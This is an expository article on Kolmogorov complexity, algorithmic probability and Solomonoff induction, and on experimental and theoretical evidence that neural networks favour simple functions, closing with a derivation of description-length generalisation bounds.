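# Kolmogorov complexity and algorithmic probability in AI generalisation, agent behaviour and alignment

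## What are Kolmogorov complexity and algorithmic probability?

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. Algorithmic probability is the chance that a computer running a randomly chosen program produces that object. Each nearly determines the other, because random programs are more likely to produce objects that have short programs. Both belong to algorithmic information theory, a branch of theoretical computer science that dates from the 1960s.

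Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the shortest-program idea independently. Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting on artificial intelligence, published first, in a technical report of November 1960 and then in a two-part journal paper of 1964. He wanted a general theory of prediction, and Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe the complexity measure as a side product of that search. Kolmogorov, who started from questions about information and randomness, dated his discovery to 1963–1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work, and published it in 1965. Chaitin's first paper on the subject followed in 1966. The measure is usually named after Kolmogorov, although he cited Solomonoff's work from 1968 onward. Leonid Levin later gave algorithmic probability its modern form and proved the theorem that relates it to program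 length.

### The shortest program

Fix one universal computer U, meaning a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Proofs usually take a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, but a Python or LISP interpreter with unlimited memory would serve. This is the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is then

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

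where p ranges over programs and |p| is the length of p in bits.

One technical condition is that no valid program may be the beginning of another. Programs that meet this condition are called prefix programs, and they mark their own end, much as programs in real languages do with opening and closing instructions. The condition matters when we assign probabilities to programs. The natural weight for a program p is 2^(−|p|), the chance that |p| coin flips produce it. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows that without the condition, the weights of the programs for x add up to infinity. Some machine ignores its input and always prints x, so the code for that machine followed by any string is a program for x. There are 2^n strings of length n, and each contributes a factor of 2^(−n) to its program's weight, so every length adds the same amount to the total.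 With prefix programs the total cannot exceed 1, because no infinite sequence of coin flips can begin with two different programs. The general form of this fact is Kraft's inequality.

Suppose one string of 1,000 bits repeats 01 throughout, and another records 1,000 flips of a fair coin. The instruction "print 01, 500 times" produces the first string. It needs two bits for the pattern, about 16 bits for the number 500 in a form that marks its own end, and some more for the loop and the print command. The length of the loop and print command depends on the machine, so suppose the whole program comes to 100 bits. For the coin flips, the shortest program is normally a print command followed by the string itself. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes a standard self-delimiting code that takes n + 2 log₂ n + 1 bits for a string of n bits. That makes 1,021 bits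 here, or perhaps 1,050 with the print command.

A run of coin flips is very unlikely to have a much shorter program, because most strings are incompressible or very nearly so. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has such a program.

Under the fair coin both strings have the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so ordinary probability theory can't express the sense that the first one is special. Claude Shannon's older information theory has a similar limitation, since it measures information relative to a probability distribution. In Bédard's example, a sender wants to transmit the first ten billion decimal digits of π. The ten digits occur about equally often, so a code based on their frequencies needs around 40 billion bits, at four bits a digit. The sender could instead transmit a program of a few lines that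 computes the digits by summing a series for π.

### How much the reference machine matters

K(x) depends on U, because a string that takes one line in Python might take a page in some other language. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. For any two reference machines U and V there is a constant c, the same for every string x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof is short. To run a V-program on U, put an interpreter for V in front of it. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter, and the same holds with the machines swapped. (The theorem covers universal machines that simulate others at a fixed extra cost. A perverse one that accepted a program only as a long row of ones, with the count encoding the program, would fall outside it.)

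The constant matters little for long data. An interpreter of 100,000 bits is about 12 kilobytes, which is negligible next to a gigabyte of text. The theory is therefore most useful for describing how K grows as strings get longer, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a statement such as "K(a) = b" does not mean very much on its own.

For small objects, the choice of machine can determine which of two objects is simpler. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper about the complexity of short sequences, points out that for any sequence, some machine gives it minimal complexity. We can easily build one by altering U so that the one-bit program "0" prints the 1,000 coin flips above, and putting a 1 in front of every other program. The new machine is still universal, and the invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about 1,050. But the coin flips now have a complexity of 1 bit and the alternating string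 about 101, so the coin flips have become the simpler of the two. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, which makes estimates for short strings unstable.

In practice, people choose a machine that seems natural, such as the interpreter of a familiar programming language, and hope that the constants stay small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. An argument for preferring one small hypothesis to another because it is a few dozen bits shorter is therefore weak unless the difference persists on other machines.

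### Random programs and Solomonoff induction

Now let coin flips write the program, with a fresh flip each time U has to read another bit. The chance of hitting on a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), so the chance that the output is x is the sum

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), taken over all programs p with U(p) = x.

This is called algorithmic probability. When it is used as a Bayesian prior, it is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. Its values add up to less than 1 because some random programs run forever without producing a final output.

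The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)), so m(x) is at least that large. It could in principle be far larger. If a string has three programs of minimal length and four that are one bit longer, the sum already stands at five times 2^(−K(x)), and one might expect this factor to grow without limit for longer and longer strings. Levin's coding theorem rules that out. There is a constant c, which depends only on the machine, such that for every x

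2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x)).

Equivalently, K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1), where O(1) stands for an error that stays within a fixed bound.

The proof shows that if enough long programs produce the same string, a short program does too. A procedure runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the weight behind each output. Each time a string's total reaches 2^(−n) for a new whole number n, the procedure reserves a codeword of n + 1 bits for that string. The totals sum to at most 1, so Kraft's inequality guarantees that there are enough codewords. A string with a lot of weight therefore gets a short codeword, and that codeword combined with the fixed code for the procedure is a program for the string. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) derives the corollary that, once a string x has appeared, the probability that its program was at least k bits longer than the shortest one is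 at most a constant times 2^(−k).

By the theorem, the alternating 1,000-bit string has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The probability of the 1,000-bit string of coin flips is between 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰ and 2⁻⁹⁸⁰, except in about one case in a million. The alternating string is therefore about 10²⁶⁵ to 10²⁸⁶ times as probable, up to the theorem's constant, whereas fair coin flips would produce either string with equal probability.

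Prediction needs a small change of set-up, since data arrive one piece at a time. Let M(x) be the probability that the output of U begins with x, whatever comes after. The probability that the next bit is b is then M(xb)/M(x). (For M the match with program length is a little looser: the gap can grow with the logarithm of the complexity.)

Bayes' rule gives the same formula if each program p is treated as a hypothesis with prior weight 2^(−|p|). A program's likelihood is 1 if its output agrees with the data so far and 0 if it doesn't. Updating therefore removes every program that disagrees with the data and rescales the weights of the rest, and the prediction is the weighted average over the remaining programs. This procedure is called Solomonoff induction. For example, after 1,000 alternating bits, the programs "alternate forever" and "alternate for 1,000 bits, then print zeros" both remain.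 The second program must contain the number 1,000 and an instruction to switch. If that takes 30 extra bits, its weight is about a billionth of the first program's.

Solomonoff proved that if the data come from any computable probability distribution μ, the expected squared errors of these predictions, summed over an infinite sequence, are at most K(μ) · (ln 2)/2 (*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*). For a sequence without any randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) limits the total number of wrong guesses to about 1.4 times the length in bits of a program that generates it. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, there will be at most about 140 wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. The data may also mix pattern with noise, as in Gács and Vitányi's example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are those of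 π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The predictions approach certainty on the even-numbered bits and a probability of one half on the odd-numbered bits.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of reference machine. This is true, but the bounds depend on program length on the chosen machine, so a terrible choice can delay this success by as many mistakes as the interpreter has bits, or more. Gács and Vitányi accept as justified the further criticism that the theorem covers sources a computer could simulate, but no computer can run the predictor itself.

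### Conditional complexity

K(x|y), the conditional complexity of x given y, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Flipping every bit of the coin-flip string produces a string that is just as random and has a complexity of about 1,050 bits on its own. Given the original string, its complexity is a few dozen bits, which is enough for a program that inverts its input.

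The chain rule connects the two notions:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x*) + O(1).

Here K(x, y) is the complexity of the pair and x* is the shortest program for x. The shortest description of a pair is about as long as the shortest description of the first item plus a description of whatever the second adds. The coin flips and their mirror image together take a little over 1,050 bits to describe, rather than 2,100. The rule uses x* because it holds slightly more information than x. Running x* produces x, and its length is K(x), which nobody can work out from x alone. If the formula used x instead, the error could grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

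Functions, probability distributions and rules of behaviour have a Kolmogorov complexity, just as strings do, once we fix a way to encode them in bits. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that switching from one computable encoding to another changes K by at most a constant.

### Why nobody can compute K

The proof that no program computes K is a formal version of the Berry paradox. Bédard states the paradox with the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which describes that number in nineteen syllables.

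To prove that K is uncomputable, suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute it. A second program could use that program to go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Besides the first program, it would need only a search loop and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to encode. So a program of little more than 10,000 bits would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K.

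An algorithm can still compute upper bounds on K. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the standard method, which is to run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has produced the target so far. The estimate never rises, but there is no general way to tell whether it has reached K, since a shorter program that produces the target may still be running.

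Lower bounds on complexity are much harder to prove. Chaitin showed that no system of axioms can prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain limit, which is roughly the complexity of the axioms themselves. Suppose, as Bédard does for illustration, that the standard axioms of mathematics have a complexity of 5,000 bits. The overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings are more complex than that, but the axioms cannot prove it for any of them. The same asymmetry affects every application, because finding a short program for an object shows that it is simple, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is complex.

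### What researchers measure instead

Any complexity value measured in an experiment is a description length, the number of bits a particular computable code needs to describe the object. It is an upper bound on the object's Kolmogorov complexity K, up to a constant for the decoder.

The most common code is Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind zip files, which replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues, 2026) used the zlib compressor in this way. It found that the compressor's own overhead dominates the result for series of fewer than 100 values, and it recommends using at least 500. Converting the numbers to bytes in different ways changed the absolute figures but hardly affected the ranking of series from simple to complex, with rank correlations above 0.99. This suggests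 that such measures are reliable for comparing series under one fixed scheme, but not as absolute values. A deeper limitation is that this type of compressor detects little besides repetition, so zlib compresses the digits of π no better than random digits, even though a short program can generate them.

For very short strings, researchers can instead use the coding theorem to estimate K from how often a string is produced. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) describes running huge numbers of small Turing machines, counting how often each string comes out, and taking minus the logarithm of that frequency as the estimate of K. There are about 27 trillion machines with five states and two symbols, and with six states researchers can cover only some of the machines. Larger objects have to be split into small blocks. The method can pick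 up regularities that statistical compressors miss, but choosing which machines to enumerate is again a choice of reference machine.

Two-part codes split the description into a theory and the data as encoded with the theory's help. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, the preferred theory is the one for which the two parts add up to the fewest bits. Suppose 1,000 flips of a coin come up heads 700 times. Writing out every flip takes 1,000 bits. Stating the number of heads takes 10 bits, and identifying the right sequence among all those with exactly 700 heads takes about 876 more, or 886 in total. A theory that listed every flip would need no second part, but it would take 1,000 bits itself and so save nothing. Counting both parts therefore penalises theories that memorise the data, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi present the principle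 as a mathematical form of Occam's razor.

K also ignores how long a program runs, and a short program that needs longer than the age of the universe is of little use to anyone. Levin's time-bounded measure charges for it:

Kt(x) = min ( |p| + log₂ t ),

where t is the number of steps that p takes to produce x. Doubling the running time costs one bit, so a million steps cost about 20. This version is computable, if very slowly. The program that simply prints x sets a ceiling, and any better program must be shorter than the ceiling and must finish within a known number of steps, which leaves a finite search. Priors that penalise running time in this spirit are speed priors.

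### Where AI comes in

The first use in AI is to explain generalisation, a trained model's ability to do well on new data. Infinitely many functions fit any training set. A learner with a simplicity bias, which favours functions with short descriptions, would tend to pick functions that also fit new data from the same source. There is evidence that neural networks have such a bias.

The second use concerns agents. AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises reward using a universal prior over environments instead of sequences. Theorists treat it as a limit case of intelligent behaviour. An outside observer can also use the prior to infer an agent's goals from its actions.

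The third use is in specifying objectives. If what people want from an AI system has no short description, developers cannot simply write it down, and a learner that favours simplicity may settle on a goal with a shorter description that matches it during training. Conditional complexity is relevant here because a system that already contains a detailed model of human beings might need far fewer additional bits to specify what they value.

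## Are neural networks biased towards simple functions?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its parameters, the adjustable numbers (mostly strengths of connections between units) that training sets. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples. Large networks usually do well on new data, although classical statistics predicts that a model with more parameters than examples will overfit, which means that it will reproduce chance patterns in its training data and do badly on anything new. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why they do well, and thirty years later Mingard, Rees and colleagues reported in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* that there was still no consensus on the answer.

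A network that fits its training set perfectly can still label new data in many ways. For 1,000 new photographs and two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, all compatible with a perfect training score, and nearly all are right only about half the time. Networks can learn solutions that fail to generalise. Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and networks memorised them in not much more time than they needed to learn the true labels. On new photographs, a network trained this way does no better than chance. Since the same network could also memorise the true labels without generalising, some inductive bias must favour solutions that generalise.

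The research in this section is about why neural networks generalise at all. Practitioners mostly care about the narrower problem of gaining a few more percent of accuracy by adjusting a network that already works.

### From parameters to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the answer in the way parameters translate into functions. Many different settings of the parameters make a network compute the same function. The parameter-function map takes each setting θ to the function f_θ that the network then computes. The prior over functions is the probability of landing on f with random parameters:

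P(f) = Pr[ f_θ = f ], with θ drawn at random.

We can think of P(f) as the share of parameter space that produces f. Training searches this space, so it should tend to find functions with a large share, unless the search is itself strongly biased.

We have some reason to expect neural networks to be biased towards simple functions. By Levin's coding theorem, a universal machine that runs random programs produces simple outputs most often. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because they are not universal machines, but in 2018 Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a weaker, related result that applies to a wide range of computable maps.

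An upper limit of this type follows by the method that proves the coding theorem. Let g be a map that takes n input bits to some output, and let P(x) be the fraction of the 2ⁿ inputs that g sends to x. A program that contains g and n can run g on every input, count how often each output occurs and give x a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. The program and the codeword together describe x, so

K(x) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + K(g) + K(n) + O(1).

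Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + K(g) + K(n) + O(1)). If g and n are simple, a complex output must therefore be improbable. For practical use, Dingle and colleagues replace K with a computable estimate K̃ and write

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x.

Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions under which a map may show this pattern:

- The map is simple compared with its typical outputs.
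- It has many more inputs than outputs, since otherwise the probabilities couldn't vary much.
- The number of outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear.
- It doesn't mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which a compressor would wrongly score as complex.

They argue that neural networks meet these conditions. A short procedure can read the parameters, fill in the architecture and evaluate the network on every input. For a function of n binary inputs, the procedure's length grows only logarithmically with n, whereas writing out a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits. They concede that the last condition is the least understood.

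The bound sets a maximum probability for each output, but the actual probability can be much lower. Consider a map that copies the first 128 bits of its input and ignores the rest. The map is simple and has far more inputs than outputs, yet every output has the same probability, 2⁻¹²⁸. It still obeys the bound, because simple outputs are allowed a high probability but don't have to reach it. (The map is linear, and the list excludes linear maps because of cases like this.) *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that although the bound predicts that a biased network will favour simplicity, it doesn't explain why networks are biased.

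They add that the rigorous result holds only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. In the experiments below, each function is a string of 128 bits, while a program that builds and runs a neural network would take some hundreds of bits in most languages. The term K(g) is then larger than the complexity of almost any function in the experiment, so the proved upper bound on probability is above 1 and rules out nothing. For networks of this size, the bound with fitted constants is therefore an empirical regularity.

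### Counting what random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues chose a network small enough that they could count its functions, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. A function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so we can write it as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). The team checked that the network could express almost all of them.

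They then drew random parameters up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced. A few functions came up very often. If all functions were equally probable, the chance of seeing even one function twice would be below one in 10¹⁸. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸), a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable constant. By that formula, the most common function takes about 1.1% of all draws, and the rarest is 2¹²⁸ times less probable. The estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude comes from this formula. Ten billion draws can cover at most about ten of those orders, and the rest are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

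The team measured each function's complexity by applying a version of Lempel-Ziv compression to its 128-bit string. Every function with a high probability had low complexity by this measure. The distribution of the random parameters had little effect on P(f). When the team trained the network on some of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest, its error grew with the complexity of the function that generated the labels.

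Nobody can count functions this way for a large network, so the check on CIFAR-10 was less direct. The team drew 250 random parameter settings for a four-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, and recorded how each setting labelled 1,000 random images. Any particular labelling is too rare to come up twice, so they estimated its probability with a Gaussian process, which is what a random network becomes as its layers grow infinitely wide. They scored complexity by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes lie around the data. More probable labellings had lower scores. This agrees with the result for the small network, although both quantities are proxies, since the probability comes from an idealised network and the complexity score is not a description length.

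### A proof for the smallest network

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a bias exists in the perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of n binary inputs for which it outputs 1. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the other weights are, then every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

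The proof first draws the sizes of the weights and then their signs. With two weights of sizes 3 and 1, there are four equally likely choices of sign. The weights (3, 1) give a positive sum for three of the four possible inputs, (3, −1) for two, (−3, 1) for one, and (−3, −1) for none. The proof shows that, for any number of weights and any sizes, each choice of signs produces a different t, so all values of t are equally likely.

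The number of functions varies greatly with t. With seven inputs, only one function has t = 0, so it gets the whole 1/128. A perceptron can express seven functions with t = 1, and they share another 1/128. Far more functions share the 1/128 for t = 64. An individual function is therefore much more probable, on average, if it gives the same answer almost everywhere. Such functions are also simple, because a short list of exceptions describes them.

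Simple functions need not be lopsided, because the string 0101… is half ones and still very simple. The theorem thus covers only part of what simplicity means. Among functions with the same t, the team often observed a further bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but they did not prove it, and its strength depended on how they drew the weights. They also proved that, in infinitely wide networks, adding more layers of ReLUs strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions. ReLUs, which Valle Pérez and colleagues also used, are units that pass on positive sums and replace negative sums with zero.

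### Turning the bias down

This evidence doesn't show that simplicity bias makes networks generalise, because some other property of networks might be responsible. To test this, researchers need networks that differ in the strength of the bias, but in ReLU networks the bias hardly changes however they vary the random weights.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues got around this with tanh units, which map their input smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. In a tanh network, the bias depends on σ_w, the standard deviation of the random initial weights. Above a threshold near σ_w = 1, the network enters a regime physicists call chaotic, in which even similar inputs become less alike from layer to layer. Mingard, Rees and colleagues show that in the limit of infinite depth, infinite width and infinitely large weights, the outputs for different inputs are unrelated, so every function on m inputs has probability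 2⁻ᵐ. Networks in this limit have no simplicity bias, and a network can be brought gradually closer to it by increasing its depth, width and σ_w.

The team used networks with ten layers of 40 units, again with seven binary inputs, and compared σ_w = 1, where the prior resembles that of a ReLU network, with σ_w = 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, then tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. Their baseline was an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) functions that fit the training data. It did no better than chance on the test inputs.

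On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 generalised much better than the one with σ_w = 8. With σ_w = 1, the most common solution was typically simpler than the target, while σ_w = 8 typically led to more complex solutions. The advantage of σ_w = 1 shrank as the target became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

The "no free lunch" theorems imply that all learners have the same error, one half, when averaged over every possible target. A learner that beats chance on simple functions must therefore do slightly worse than chance on some complex ones. This means simplicity bias is useful only if real problems are simple, and some evidence suggests they are. An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, consists of 784 numbers, but Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite an estimate that the images vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. For CIFAR-10,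 the corresponding figures are 3,072 and about 35.

### Why a slightly weaker bias is not enough

The network with σ_w = 8 is still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that it produces each of the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. It still generalises poorly, and they attribute this to the very large number of complex functions.

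The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, because each additional bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. There are therefore about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions with a complexity of 100 bits as with 20 bits. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), each 100-bit function is 2⁸⁰ times less probable than each 20-bit function, and the two factors cancel. A random network is then as likely to compute a function with a complexity of 100 bits as one with 20.

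Now weaken the bias so that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.8K). Each 100-bit function is still 2⁶⁴ times less probable than a 20-bit one, which sounds like an enormous preference for simplicity. But with 2⁸⁰ times as many of them, a random network is 2¹⁶ times, or about 65,000 times, more likely to compute a 100-bit function. For a general exponent α, the total probability at complexity K is

P(K) ∝ 2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K),

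which is flat for α = 1 and rises exponentially for anything less. The perceptron theorem has the same structure, since each value of t gets an equal total however many functions share it.

In a sample of 100 million random networks, P(K) was nearly flat for σ_w = 1 and heavily weighted towards complex functions for σ_w = 8. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting them all. This is enough to concentrate the probability near the complexity of the target if the prior is spread about evenly across levels of complexity, but if the prior puts nearly all its probability on complex functions, there are so many wrong functions that a great number still fit the training data.

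To turn this into a prediction, the team multiplied P(K) at each level of complexity by the average survival probability of the five most accurate functions at that level. They used no information about the training algorithm. The prediction captured the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, for several targets and training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

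In a further experiment, they trained on 100 inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. The unbiased learner's error rose in proportion to the limit once the limit exceeded the target's complexity. For the network with σ_w = 1, the error hardly changed. A network with a strong enough bias towards simplicity rarely finds complex solutions, so excluding them makes little difference. This largely explains why being able to represent 2¹²⁸ functions doesn't harm generalisation.

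The 2023 preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues) described the bias as "strong enough to counteract" the growth in the number of functions. The abstract of the journal version claims that the bias counteracts this growth "exactly". The preprint's wording fits the evidence better, because the measured distribution is only nearly flat, and both the count of functions and their probability depend on a Lempel-Ziv score in place of K.

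The same pattern appeared on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the team trained networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 and 5,000 images. Larger σ_w and greater depth, which both push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime, led to larger errors. When the team replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased network lost part of its advantage. The team could not calculate the survival probabilities for systems this large, so the claim that the same mechanism is at work is based on their resemblance to the small network.

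σ_w also determines where training starts, so the drop in performance might occur because large initial weights make training go worse, and not because of the prior. The best reply to this objection is that the successful prediction for the Boolean network used the prior and the data but no property of the optimiser. There is no such prediction for the image data, so the objection is stronger there.

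### What the complexity score measures

The Lempel-Ziv score in these experiments is the number of distinct "words" a compressor needs as it reads the string, averaged over forward and backward readings and multiplied by log₂ of the string's length. A special rule gives a string of 128 zeros a score of 7. The score depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed. That order is not part of the function, and scrambling it would make simple functions look complex. Mingard, Rees and colleagues list the inputs in ascending binary order and reply that a scrambled order would take extra bits to specify.

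This is a fair reply, but it again depends partly on a natural choice of code, as with any short string. The better defence is that different scores agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and with two scores of how easily a change in the input alters the output. All the scores correlated with one another, though not perfectly. According to Mingard, Rees and colleagues, nobody had yet made such a comparison for image data like MNIST and CIFAR-10.

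### Simple functions that networks rarely produce

The bound only sets an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be improbable. Mingard, Rees and colleagues give an example with five binary inputs, where a function is a string of 32 bits. They use 0011 repeated eight times as a simple target, and 1001 repeated eight times as an equally simple pattern that a network has difficulty producing. The second string never appeared in 100 million random draws.

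With the inputs in ascending order, the string of repeated 0011s is the function that copies the fourth input, and the string of repeated 1001s is the function that outputs 1 when the last two inputs agree. Either takes one short line in any programming language. But a single perceptron can easily copy one input, while Minsky and Papert showed that it cannot compare two. This suggests that a network's standard of simplicity overlaps with a programming language's but doesn't match it. Parity, the function that outputs whether the number of ones is odd, is a more extreme case. Its program is tiny, yet a trained network can do worse than chance on new inputs.

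Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found outputs like these in all four of the maps they examined, which included predicted shapes of RNA molecules and random polynomial curves but no neural networks. Their explanation is that an ordinary map, unlike a universal machine, cannot run every program. On a universal machine, a string's shortest program alone gives it a probability of at least 2^(−K). An ordinary map may have no efficient way to produce a particular simple pattern, or no way at all, so this lower limit no longer applies, although the upper limit still does.

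They also tested how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more probable. Picking the simpler output was right 78% to 82% of the time for pairs produced by random inputs to the map, and 63% to 80% of the time for pairs picked from the list of known outputs with equal probability. Blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. They regard the 63% as the most reliable of these figures, because it came from the only map they had sampled thoroughly.

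Outputs near the ceiling take up most of the total probability, so the function a random network computes usually has about the probability predicted from its complexity. But the function someone wants a network to learn comes from the world, so there is no particular reason to expect it to lie near the ceiling. It is therefore safer to say that networks favour simple functions than that they will find a particular simple function.

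### Architecture or optimiser?

The account so far attributes generalisation to the architecture, through P(f). In practice, developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Many researchers have looked for the source of generalisation in SGD itself. Their evidence includes a proof that, for linear models on cleanly separable data, SGD converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

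One way to test whether SGD adds its own bias is to compare two probabilities for each function f that fits the training set S. The first, P_SGD(f|S), is the probability that training from a random starting point ends at f. The second, P_B(f|S), is the probability of getting f by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit S. It equals P(f), the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce f, divided by the total probability of all functions that fit S. If the two probabilities agree, SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler with P(f) as its prior and adds little bias of its own.

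Valle Pérez and colleagues made this comparison for their seven-input network, with training sets of 118 inputs. Plain SGD often failed to reach zero errors on Boolean functions, so they used two related methods, the popular Adam and one that trains more on examples the network has recently got wrong. They calculated the second probability with a Gaussian process. The two probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, but the agreement was significantly worse when they assumed smaller random weights for the Gaussian process. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, 2021) extended the test to several architectures, with images and film reviews as data. According to a summary by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, the two probabilities were approximately equal for typical training settings.

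Gaussian processes provide a second argument that generalisation comes from the architecture rather than SGD. They use the prior of a very wide network and involve no SGD, yet they generalise nearly as well as trained networks on standard image data. Ordinary gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at each step, also performs within a few percent of SGD.

There is also evidence against this view, some of it from the same researchers. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the weights of trained networks had about a tenth of the variance their calculations had assumed. With the measured variance, their theoretical guarantee on the error (a PAC-Bayes bound) rose above 50%, which is no better than guessing. They took this as a possible sign that SGD prefers better solutions than the parameter-function map alone would suggest. Training with small batches can also improve accuracy by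 up to 5% over large ones. Finite-width networks learn features, meaning that their internal representations adapt to the data during training, which the standard infinitely wide models cannot do. Mingard, Rees and colleagues expect feature learning to be an important reason why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

The architecture seems to be enough to explain why small networks and simple image classifiers don't overfit badly. There is much less evidence for larger systems. For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, Bhattamishra and colleagues reported in 2022 that random networks favour Boolean functions whose output seldom changes when one input flips, which is a form of simplicity. But this test, too, used small Boolean problems. The Bayesian analysis also assumes a network that sorts inputs into classes and makes no errors on its training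 data, whereas a language model predicts text that nobody could predict perfectly.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues stated in their preprint that simplicity bias "plays an important role" in models such as GPT-4. In the journal version, they say only that it may play such a role, and they attribute much of the recent progress in these models to biases from the optimiser.

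## How far does a short description guarantee good performance on new data?

Most of the experiments on simplicity bias used small networks. A separate line of work proves guarantees that hold for models of any size, whatever training method produced them. Suppose training on n examples produces a model that has a description of L bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

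This is a generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on a model's error on new data from the same source as its training data. δ is the risk we accept that the training examples are unrepresentative by chance.

### Deriving the bound

Start with a single model h that someone picked before looking at any data. Let R(h) be its error rate on the source and R̂(h) its error rate on n examples drawn independently from that source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that the sample flatters the model by t or more:

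Pr[ R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t ] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

With 1,000 examples, for instance, the chance that the true error exceeds the observed error by 0.039 or more is at most about 5%.

A trained model is different, because training searches a huge set of candidates for one that does well on these same examples. Some bad candidates will do well by luck. If 1,000 people each flip a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, although this is very unlikely for any one person.

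The guarantee therefore has to cover all candidates at once. The chance that at least one of them misleads us is no larger than the sum of their individual chances (the union bound). We can divide the total risk δ among the candidates as we like, as long as we do so before seeing the data. Give each model h the share δ · 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is its length in some prefix code. By Kraft's inequality these shares add up to at most δ. Now choose t separately for each model so that its chance of misleading us equals its share:

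e^(−2nt²) = δ · 2^(−L(h)).

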